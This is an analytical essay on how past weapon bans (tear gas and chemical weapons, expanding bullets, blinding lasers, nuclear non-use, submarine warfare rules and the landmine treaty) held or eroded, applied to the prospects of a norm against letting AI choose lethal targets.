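Ukraine first accused Russia of using chemical weapons in September 2022, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander claimed to have dropped gas grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. A year later the OPCW still considered the two sides' accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", the Kyiv Independent reported.

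In November 2024, the OPCW announced that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS tear gas in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench (OPCW, 2024). In February 2025, it confirmed CS in samples from three more incidents (OPCW, 2025).

The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), published that June, describes another incident. On 28 February 2025, near the village of Mariivka, a Ukrainian border guard intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and recognised power lines close to his position. His commander shot at the drone, which came down and caught fire. The laboratories found CS, or chemicals related to it, in two grenades at the site and in the surrounding soil and plants, with traces on the drone's frame.

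These reports identified the chemical but did not determine who had used it. A Ukrainian investigation that became public in November 2026 was the first to link the gas to Russia's military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). It examined a grenade that a drone had dropped on a border guards' post in September 2024, and its evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) identifies the drone as a Mavic 3, a model sold in shops for aerial photography. The OPCW judged that the investigators had handled their evidence properly, but it has not said who was responsible.

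Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy dismissed the Telegram post as a fabrication (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an immediate end to the use of riot control agents in the war and for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW's procedures (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026).

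Ukraine counts about 14,000 incidents of Russian chemical weapons use since 2022, including 3,000 after which soldiers needed medical attention. Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that such attacks had become "standard practice", according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The ministry cited a Ukrainian figure of at least three deaths directly from chemical exposure, but said that many more soldiers had died because the gas drove them out of cover and into conventional fire. Reuters said in *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) that it could not verify the use of banned chemicals by either side.

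Police use of tear gas probably made this breach easier. States may lawfully hold it for policing, so their stocks don't arouse suspicion. Longuet reports that 138 states had declared their riot control agents by the end of 2015. Police use may also have softened the reaction abroad. Allison and colleagues suspect that people feel little aversion to soldiers using a gas that governments lawfully use on their own citizens, though their experiment did not test this.

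Familiarity explains the timing much less well. Russians were as familiar with tear gas in 2022 as in 2024, yet its use grew enormously in between. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, attributes the growth to Russia's "lack of rapid success" and to a new type of gas grenade that reached its forces in late 2023. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its account makes military sense, because a gas that could empty a trench became useful once both armies had dug in.

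The Dutch and German services also reported that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies fired in the First World War and that the Convention bans under any circumstances. The United States had made the same accusation in 2024, and Russia denied it. Chloropicrin has a civilian use as a soil fumigant, but police don't spray it on crowds. If the reports are right, Russia has escalated from a gas that people know from policing to one that they don't, as Longuet feared, and familiarity cannot explain that step. The three OPCW reports of 2024 and 2025 concern only tear gas, and there is no comparable evidence of mustard gas or nerve agents at the front. Most of the ban has therefore held, though the use of tear gas has weakened it.

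Russian attitudes toward the norm against gas seem to vary with rank. The government denies the attacks, so it still thinks breaking the norm could embarrass it. The battalion commander who claimed responsibility for a gas attack evidently did not expect to suffer for it.

### How governments defended the ban in Syria

Syria's government broke the ban much more severely. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of civilians, or more than 1,400 by the American government's estimate. The United States threatened air strikes. Under an arrangement negotiated by Russia and the United States, Syria then joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

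Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks, using sarin again in 2017 and dropping cylinders of chlorine from helicopters on rebel-held towns. The disarmament plan had not removed chlorine from the country because it has many civilian uses. Its availability made it easier for the attackers to obtain a weapon and to deny having used it, since traces of chlorine at the site of an attack prove less than traces of sarin. Syria and its ally Russia blamed rebels or called the evidence fake, but no government argued that chlorine's civilian uses made chlorine bombs acceptable.

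Other governments responded with force and new institutions. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and Britain and France joined further strikes in 2018. When Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW body that had been identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks, OPCW members voted to give their own organisation that power. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW's investigators were still at work in 2026, when Ukraine's delegation welcomed their fifth report. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians.

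None of this protected the people of Kafr Zeita. But the violations did not become precedents, and the ban ended up with a better means of assigning blame than it had in 2013. This record fits Percy and Sandholtz's claim that norms can recover from long periods of violation. The recovery required a standing organisation, laboratories and governments willing to make sacrifices, and the norm against machine killing does not yet have any of these.

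### Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

Police use has done more to weaken the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and make a wider wound. Police in New York, France and Switzerland use them, partly because a bullet that stops in its target is less likely to hit a bystander. Longuet adds that police ammunition generally carries less energy than a military rifle round, so the wounds are often less severe than those the delegates at The Hague had in mind.

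The ban on expanding bullets was weak from the beginning. Trabucco notes that many colonial powers held that it covered only wars between European nations. The US Defense Department went further in its June 2015 *Law of War Manual*, which says that the law of war does not prohibit these bullets in general. It argues partly that "expanding bullets are widely used by law enforcement agencies today", which it takes as a sign that states do not regard them as inherently inhumane. Just Security lists two other grounds. The United States never joined the declaration, and a 2013 department review concluded that the declaration does not bind states outside it.

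This is the clearest case in which officials used an ordinary civilian practice to loosen a rule of war. The argument probably did more to support a position the United States already held than to create a new one. But it appeared in an official manual, so military lawyers could rely on it. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, sees signs of a narrower exception elsewhere, for soldiers on "police like" operations. Such an exception shrinks the ban without ending it, and is based on the distinction between policing and war already present in civilian practice.

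The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, has survived. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Lasers were already common and became more so, in disc players, shop scanners, office pointers and eye surgery, yet no army is known to have made such weapons a regular part of its arsenal. Armies gave up little, since the rule still allowed the lasers they wanted, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs. The case therefore can't show how well a more demanding ban would hold up as its technology became familiar, but it does show that a technology can spread through daily life without its banned use spreading too.

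### Which weapons Americans reject

History offers few cases, and the outcome of each has several possible causes. Allison and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes in a January 2023 survey experiment with 1,046 American adults. They used a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a choice and measure the effect of each.

Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes varied in weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), chance of success (65% or 95%) and number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike on a five-point scale and chose one from each pair.

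Approval was highest for cyber attacks, followed closely by conventional attacks, then cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. The order held when expected deaths and the chance of success were the same. Replacing a conventional weapon with a chemical one lowered approval by 0.73 points, while raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased it by only 0.18.

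Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most, since 71% of respondents called them very important and 58% said the same of the type of weapon. But in some comparisons, their estimates make the type of weapon look at least as powerful. For example, the penalty for a chemical weapon was larger than the 0.57-point penalty for killing "a massive amount" of people instead of "some".

That is encouraging for a norm against autonomous weapons, because it suggests that people can object to a means of killing even when it works well and kills no more people than another. But the experiment did not include autonomous weapons, and it did not separate tear gas from nerve agents, so it cannot show whether police use makes a chemical more acceptable. The respondents came from an online panel of volunteers in one country and judged an imaginary war. Allison and colleagues suggest that there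 have not yet been long campaigns against weapons with AI targeting like those that made people recoil from gas, and that the precision of these weapons may make them easier to accept.

### From banned substances to forbidden decisions

The treaties on gas and lasers allow civilian uses of the technology because they regulate the purposes it serves. A norm against delegating lethal decisions to AI could work the same way, allowing software to approve loans, steer buses and sort X-rays but requiring a person to decide whom to kill. People have lived with similar arrangements for a century, so the spread of AI in offices and homes is not by itself a reason to expect the norm to fail.

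Police practice deserves more attention than chatbots do. When officials have cited civilian examples against weapon bans, the examples involved the same instrument having the same effect on the human body. The nearest equivalent would be a police robot that decided for itself when to use force. If such robots became common, a defence secretary could repeat Rusk and McNamara's argument almost word for word. Automated refusals of loans or visas support a weaker version of the argument, since they harm people without touching them.

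Software that suggests targets could come to play the role that tear gas plays in Ukraine. Armies hold it lawfully, it seems mild compared with the autonomous weapons people fear, and in some systems a small change would let it select and attack targets by itself. That change would be harder to prove than a gas attack, and Ukraine took two years to publish a case against Russia even though it had a grenade to examine.

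A technology's military value is the larger obstacle to banning it. Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power. Most armies could do without gas and blinding lasers, but the ban on tear gas did not hold where trench warfare had made the gas useful. Autonomy already has this kind of value for any force whose drones keep losing their radio links.

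## History: nuclear weapons and the attempts to make them ordinary

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although few weapons have more military value. States can therefore show restraint even with militarily valuable weapons. The case is also relevant to the worry about everyday automation, because the American government of the 1950s tried to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary while it spread nuclear technology through civilian life.

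The effort to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary was separate from the civilian nuclear programme. Officials who wanted to normalise the weapon told soldiers, allies and voters that a small atomic bomb was much like a large shell. The civilian programme's backers promoted reactors, and later nuclear explosions for digging canals, without asking anyone to think differently about war. Some people still feared that civilian explosions would change attitudes to war.

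### The bomb as an ordinary munition

The atomic bomb carried no particular stigma at first. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that about 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. President Truman nevertheless treated it differently from other weapons, giving custody of the bombs to a civilian agency and keeping the decision to use them for himself.

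Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, wanted to end the special treatment of nuclear weapons. Small "tactical" ones had become available for the battlefield, and he thought they were cheaper than large armies. On 29 October 1953 the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, adopted NSC 162/2, a policy paper under which the United States would in wartime consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

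The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what the sentence meant, as *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953) reported. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes a later wording that integrated nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal but still required the president to authorise their use. So even official policy never treated them quite like ordinary weapons such as artillery, which can be fired without the president's authorisation.

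John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, led the public campaign to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. He compared their use with the bombing of German cities and wrote in 1957 that newer designs could largely confine their destruction to chosen targets. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower remarked that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) considered this remark more an exhortation than a policy decision.

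The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary succeeded inside the armed forces but failed with the public. All the services built nuclear weapons into their plans, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy of using them first against a Soviet conventional attack. But Dulles conceded in 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and a year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy.

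Tannenwald gives much of the credit to a protest movement that grew after the first American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Tests were scattering fallout around the globe, and scientists had found radioactive strontium in milk. By the mid-1950s, American polls were shifting towards a majority against using nuclear weapons first. If repetition alone made people accept things, years of test explosions should have made them more willing to use the weapons first. But the public was also learning that the tests did harm, so the episode doesn't show how people respond to a technology that mostly works well.

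The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958 and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. In September 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He added that no nation had used a nuclear weapon in 19 years, and Schelling took him to mean that those years were an investment that any new use would destroy.

### Atoms for Peace and Project Plowshare

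Eisenhower launched the civilian programme less than six weeks after the council adopted NSC 162/2. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, he proposed that governments pool nuclear material for medicine, farming and electricity. He also said that "atomic weapons have virtually achieved conventional status within our armed services". The United States later helped dozens of countries with research reactors and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, grew out of his proposal. More than 400 power reactors now operate in about 30 countries.

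There is little sign that reactors made nuclear war more acceptable. Many governments that wanted nuclear power also opposed nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s, American activists were challenging both the weapons and the nuclear power industry, so distrust of the weapons may have spread to nuclear power.

Atoms for Peace did help nuclear weapons spread, but through materials and skills. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

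It borrowed the phrase from programmes such as Project Plowshare, which the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. The commission hoped to dig harbours and canals and release natural gas from rock. It carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan test of 1962 moved about 12 million tons of Nevada desert and left a crater nearly 400 metres wide, but also spread fallout well beyond the site. The 1963 treaty banned explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which ruled out most large canals. Gas from the later underground tests was too radioactive to sell.

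Opponents of peaceful nuclear explosions feared that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so weaken inhibitions about the weapons, much as people now worry about the effects of everyday automation. Schelling thought this was the decisive argument against them. He recalls that in the 1970s arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed, without discussion, a plan to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny bombs in underground caverns. Schelling may overstate the argument's importance. Tannenwald quotes his judgement, but she also attributes the programme's end in 1974 to doubts about feasibility, environmental damage, interference with arms control and fading enthusiasm among officials.

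Nobody knows whether peaceful nuclear explosions would have made nuclear weapons seem ordinary, as some feared, because the United States stopped before such explosions became common. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 of them between 1965 and 1988 and still did not use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. But the Soviet public heard little about the explosions, so few people are likely to have grown used to them.

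Defenders of the restraint could oppose civilian uses of nuclear explosives without opposing all civilian nuclear technology. A reactor shares physics and materials with a nuclear attack but little else, whereas digging a canal with a nuclear bomb requires detonating one. The same distinction separates chatbots from police robots that would decide for themselves when to use force.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

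The usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is fear of retaliation. To find out whether anything else mattered, Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, studied American decisions in wars against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She reasoned that if only material considerations mattered, officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, some of them should also have called nuclear use wrong, or complained that other people's belief in a taboo limited their options.

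American forces came close to disaster in Korea in 1950. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons against using the bomb: the stockpile was small, they saw few useful targets, and a disappointing result would weaken the bomb's power to deter elsewhere. A State Department official added that the world would react differently to an atomic attack even if it achieved the same results as ordinary bombs, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster". Truman himself recoiled from using it again.

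In March 1953 Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that they had to destroy the taboo against using nuclear weapons, but Dulles admitted that they could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". In May the National Security Council still approved a contingency plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo kept the United States from using the bomb casually and bought time. This is a modest claim, because the taboo might not have held if the talks had collapsed.

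The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and supply lines, perhaps killing fewer people than the war did. He did not think fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered much. Officials did fear a wider war with China, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, also found the weapons morally abhorrent.

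Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, discovered how little a nuclear weapon's physical effects mattered to whether people would accept it. In 1965 he described to State Department planners a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel pieces of metal, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. They rejected it unanimously, and still objected when he proposed setting off the explosion inside the United States.

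The 1991 Gulf War is weaker evidence, because the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. John Sununu, his chief of staff, reportedly dismissed the idea, saying "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald argues that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because decades of stigma against nuclear weapons had encouraged it to develop them.

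Her most convincing evidence comes from Eisenhower and Dulles, who complained about the taboo in private meetings. Because they disliked it, they had no reason to exaggerate its strength.

### Deterrence, prudence or taboo

Fear of retaliation is probably enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other with nuclear weapons after the late 1950s. It explains little about why the United States did not use them in Vietnam, or why Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982. Nuclear weapons also did not reliably deter states that lacked them. Iraq attacked Israel and American forces in 1991, although Israel and the United States had about 20,000 warheads between them.

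Other material explanations are stronger. A government may not use nuclear weapons because it has few bombs, no suitable targets or untrained troops. But a taboo can contribute to these conditions. American forces were unready for nuclear war in Korea partly because Truman had shown little interest in preparing for it. Tannenwald argues that the whole pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains everything.

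Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, calls non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo. He argues that leaders abstain mainly out of prudence, because using a nuclear weapon would set a precedent that might later hurt their own country. A single violation could easily end such a tradition, while a taboo would be more likely to survive because people could condemn the violator and still believe in the rule. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a moral obligation as well as a prudent habit. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the historical record cannot show which of them is right. Schelling admitted that he did not know whether a nuclear attack in Korea would have deepened the horror of Hiroshima or shown that the weapons were usable.

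The two explanations also overlap. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, criticises survey researchers for dividing all the reasons for not using nuclear weapons into "rationalist" and "normative" ones. Eisenhower fits neither category well, because he was weighing the harm that other people's moral disgust could do.

### What the public would accept

Survey experiments have cast doubt on how deep that disgust goes. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked several hundred Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill the same number of civilians. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when each had a 90% chance of success, and just over half did when the conventional strike's chance was only 45%.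 Allison and colleagues report that respondents who opposed nuclear use did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States, which supports Sagan's idea of a prudential tradition.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino modelled a harsher scenario on the end of the Second World War. An American invasion of Iran had stalled, and marching on to Tehran would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the bombing.

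Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes an experiment that Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In the scenario, terrorists in Libya were planning a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital. A nuclear strike had a 90% chance of stopping them and a conventional strike had a 45% chance, with 2,700 deaths either way. The French were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were as willing or more so. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and Israel gets none, so this willingness does not seem to follow familiarity with the civilian technology, though a few countries are only weak evidence.

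Critics say that such scenarios steer people towards supporting a nuclear strike. Respondents in the four-country study read an invented news story whose headline reported that military chiefs thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland pointed out that ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States find much more opposition. Sagan and Valentino answered that leaders would face the same kind of pressure in a crisis, and that emotions would be stronger than in any survey.

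Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that ordinary polls record considered opinions, while experiments record more emotional reactions to a particular threat. Their own study, an ordinary poll of 802 Italians in January 2025, found that 81% considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. Only 10% considered them merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. The question had no option for people who thought nuclear weapons were different but occasionally justified, which may have inflated the 81% figure.

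Of the respondents who called nuclear use always wrong, 59% cited harm to civilians or the environment, 23% cited retaliation or a dangerous precedent, and 18% said it was immoral in itself or illegal. Most of them therefore objected to consequences that a small and accurate enough weapon might avoid. Younger Italians were also more likely to accept nuclear use in some cases.

Allison and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they asked respondents about strikes on China or Russia. Given a choice between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a 65% chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. A higher chance of success raised approval of a nuclear strike only about half as much as it raised approval of a conventional one.

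The design helps explain why the results differ from those of 2013. The gap in effectiveness was smaller, respondents saw many alternatives, and the enemy had nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation drove the results, because respondents expected a counterattack about equally often after a conventional strike and a chemical one. But they did not ask respondents how bad the counterattack would be, and a nuclear reply would be much worse than a conventional one.

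### From respondents to presidents

None of these respondents had to give the order. A president would, and would also have to deal with allies, generals and the next crisis, and bear personal responsibility for the dead. Officials such as McNamara refused to contemplate nuclear attacks that a frightened public might have supported. Respondents' willingness to use nuclear weapons in a hypothetical scenario is therefore better evidence of what the public would tolerate than of what a leader would choose.

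Leaders like Eisenhower held back from using nuclear weapons because they expected public outrage. If that outrage would fade in an emergency, they overestimated the obstacle, but their belief still restrained them. A later president who reads the surveys may not make the same mistake. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which information about public opinion changed the views of British MPs, and others in which public resistance made officers warier of recommending force. Surveys on autonomous weapons need the same caution, because people who reject such a weapon in principle may accept it once they expect it to save their own soldiers.

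### The comparison with autonomous weapons

The line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one is clear, but people still had to decide that it mattered. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the smallest nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Schelling explains that a rule allowing small nuclear weapons would have had no natural stopping place, so the only stable limit was to use none. Cohen's audience applied that limit even to a nuclear weapon with conventional effects.

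Autonomy offers no comparable stopping place. Armies already use mines, homing missiles and automatic defences against incoming fire, so a rule of "none at all" is not available. "A person must choose each target" is the most promising candidate, but engineers can approach and cross that line one software function at a time. Software updates are also much harder to organise protests against than a recognisable weapon like the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill by radiation with less blast. People protested against it in 1977 and 1978, fearing it would blur the boundary between nuclear and conventional war, and President Carter shelved it.

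Opponents of a norm can also start by breaking it where nobody minds. Schelling warns that someone like Dulles might remove a barrier on an unimportant occasion so that it would not be in the way later. Bundy believed that Dulles wanted atomic bombs dropped at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces were besieging the French in 1954, partly to make their use internationally acceptable. Any such attack would have been news everywhere, but an army that lets software choose targets among enemy drones, then unmanned boats, then vehicles in empty country might attract little notice, and might weaken the norm without intending to.

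Secrecy matters even more. In 1969 Richard Nixon's staff studied nuclear strikes on North Vietnamese supply routes as part of a plan called Duck Hook, which Nixon cancelled after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have kept nuclear strikes secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. Public disapproval restrained him because he could not hide a nuclear explosion. A leader with his outlook could often hide or deny that a machine had chosen a target. When breaches can be denied, the norm depends on people like McNamara, who would refuse even if nobody found out.

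Because the use of autonomous weapons is hard to detect, restraint also can't become a tradition of the kind Johnson invoked. He could count 19 years without nuclear use because everyone knew when the last attack was. Nobody can keep such a count for autonomous weapons, since governments disagree about which weapons qualify and may not admit to using them. To last, the restraint will have to be more like Tannenwald's taboo, which could survive a violation, than Sagan's tradition, which might not.

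Nuclear weapons were also difficult to build, and Tannenwald counts their slow spread among the reasons the taboo had time to develop. Drone software spreads much faster, and it doesn't inspire the terror that nuclear war does. That terror does help discourage handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and several governments have pledged to keep people in control of them.

A strong taboo can also make other practices look better than they are. In the Gulf War, officials said they could do equivalent damage without nuclear weapons, and coalition forces used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear bomb. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo helped make such destruction seem legitimate. A taboo confined to fully autonomous weapons could likewise make it seem legitimate for an officer to approve a target every ten seconds, because the taboo wouldn't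 apply to a system with a human involved.

From the 1960s, NATO and the Soviet Union both spent money on large conventional forces so that they could fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. Schelling calls this unacknowledged arms control, and notes that the Soviet Union kept building such forces while officially denying that a non-nuclear war in Europe was possible. Armies that want people to keep choosing targets face a similar expense, because they need communications that survive jamming. Both sides in Ukraine already control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect, although the cables limit range and can snag or break.

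## History: rules of war that gave way

Armies must accept some delay or expense if they want people to keep choosing targets. In the 1930s governments agreed on a rule that put a similar burden on submarines, but the main navies of the Second World War abandoned it.

### Submarines and the duty to surface

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied an old custom of naval war to submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather, with land or another vessel nearby. A 1936 protocol opened the rule to all states, and by 1939 nearly 50 had accepted it, including Germany, Japan and the United States. Many people still remembered the Lusitania, a British liner that a German submarine had torpedoed without warning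 in 1915, killing almost 1,200 people.

To comply, a submarine had to surface, giving up the concealment that was its main protection. It had few guns and a vulnerable hull, so a single hit from a merchant ship's gun could leave it unable to dive. The captain also had to wait while people climbed into boats, which gave the ship's radio operator time to report the submarine's position to aircraft and destroyers. The submarine could rarely take the passengers aboard, because it barely had room for its own crew.

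Germany broke the rule on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, when a submarine sank the liner Athenia and killed more than 100 people. The captain said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser. Germany denied responsibility and blamed Britain, so it evidently still thought that admitting the breach would do it harm. Over the next few weeks the German naval command allowed its captains to attack ships that used their radios, then ships sailing without lights, then almost any enemy merchant ship. Meanwhile, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. These measures made it more dangerous for submarines to follow the rule and made merchant ships look less like civilian vessels.

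The United States went to war with Germany in 1917 largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the Navy Department ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that naval leaders were preparing this decision before the attack. Japan depended on ships for oil, food and raw materials, and American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost.

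At Nuremberg, Allied prosecutors charged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, with breaking the 1936 protocol. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had violated the protocol where German submarines sank neutral ships without warning in zones Germany had declared. They based none of his sentence on these violations. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison for other crimes.

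The judgment preserved the rule as law but also suggested that a navy could break it without punishment if its enemies had done the same. Later practice gives some support to Percy and Sandholtz's view that the norm did not simply disappear, since the US Navy's legal handbook still includes the 1936 rule. But the handbook lets a captain sink a merchant ship that is part of the enemy's war effort if obeying the rule would endanger his own ship or prevent him from completing his mission. In a major war, that exception could cover most of the ships the rule was meant to protect.

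Navies broke the rule limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships at different times, and military need doesn't explain why. In *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the rule with two other restraints of the period, on gas and on bombing civilians. He found that the organisational culture of a state's armed forces, meaning their ingrained beliefs about how to fight, was a better predictor of whether the state would keep a restraint than the restraint's clarity, age and breadth of support. Germany's submarine force had prepared for war on shipping and pressed for permission to wage it. The Royal Navy focused mainly on battleships, had given little thought to using submarines against merchant ships, and kept to the rule for months after Germany began breaking it.

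The American decision is harder to explain this way. The US Navy also centred on battleships and had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, yet it gave up the rule at once. Its culture may have affected the early campaign more than it affected the decision, since the navy replaced many captains for being too cautious.

A requirement that a person approve each target resembles the duty to surface, because an enemy can make either rule riskier to follow. A drone that waits for approval needs a working link to its operator, which the enemy can jam, just as it could arm merchant ships to fire on surfaced submarines. There are two reasons to expect the approval requirement to last longer than the duty to surface. Engineers can make links harder to jam, whereas nothing could make a submarine of 1940 safe on the surface. And an army that insists on approval will usually lose a drone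 when the link fails, rather than a crew of 40. If Legro is right, the requirement's survival will also depend heavily on whether officers see choosing targets as part of their profession or merely as a source of delay.

### Landmines and the states that left the ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also known as the Ottawa Convention, comes close to outlawing a way of killing in which no person decides at the moment of harm. It bans mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The treaty therefore allows soldiers to fire a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, with a switch but not to rig it to a tripwire for the victim to set off.

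Campaigners wanted mines banned mainly because they keep killing civilians long after a war ends, and only incidentally because nobody chooses the victims. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The ban had considerable success. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The ban also influenced countries that never joined the treaty. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States used the banned mines only once in the treaty's lifetime, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it offered some to Ukraine in 2024.

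In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the antipersonnel mine treaty. They argued that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated", as ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a charity that clears mines. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

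All five governments cited Russia's war against Ukraine and promised to keep observing the general law of war. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from an Estonian think tank, points to another motive in the treaty's wording. A member may leave six months after giving notice, but one involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. The clause keeps states from abandoning the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave beforehand.

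Ukraine had missed that chance. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. It had argued that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances it now faced when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to defend, because the treaty exists to restrain armies at war.

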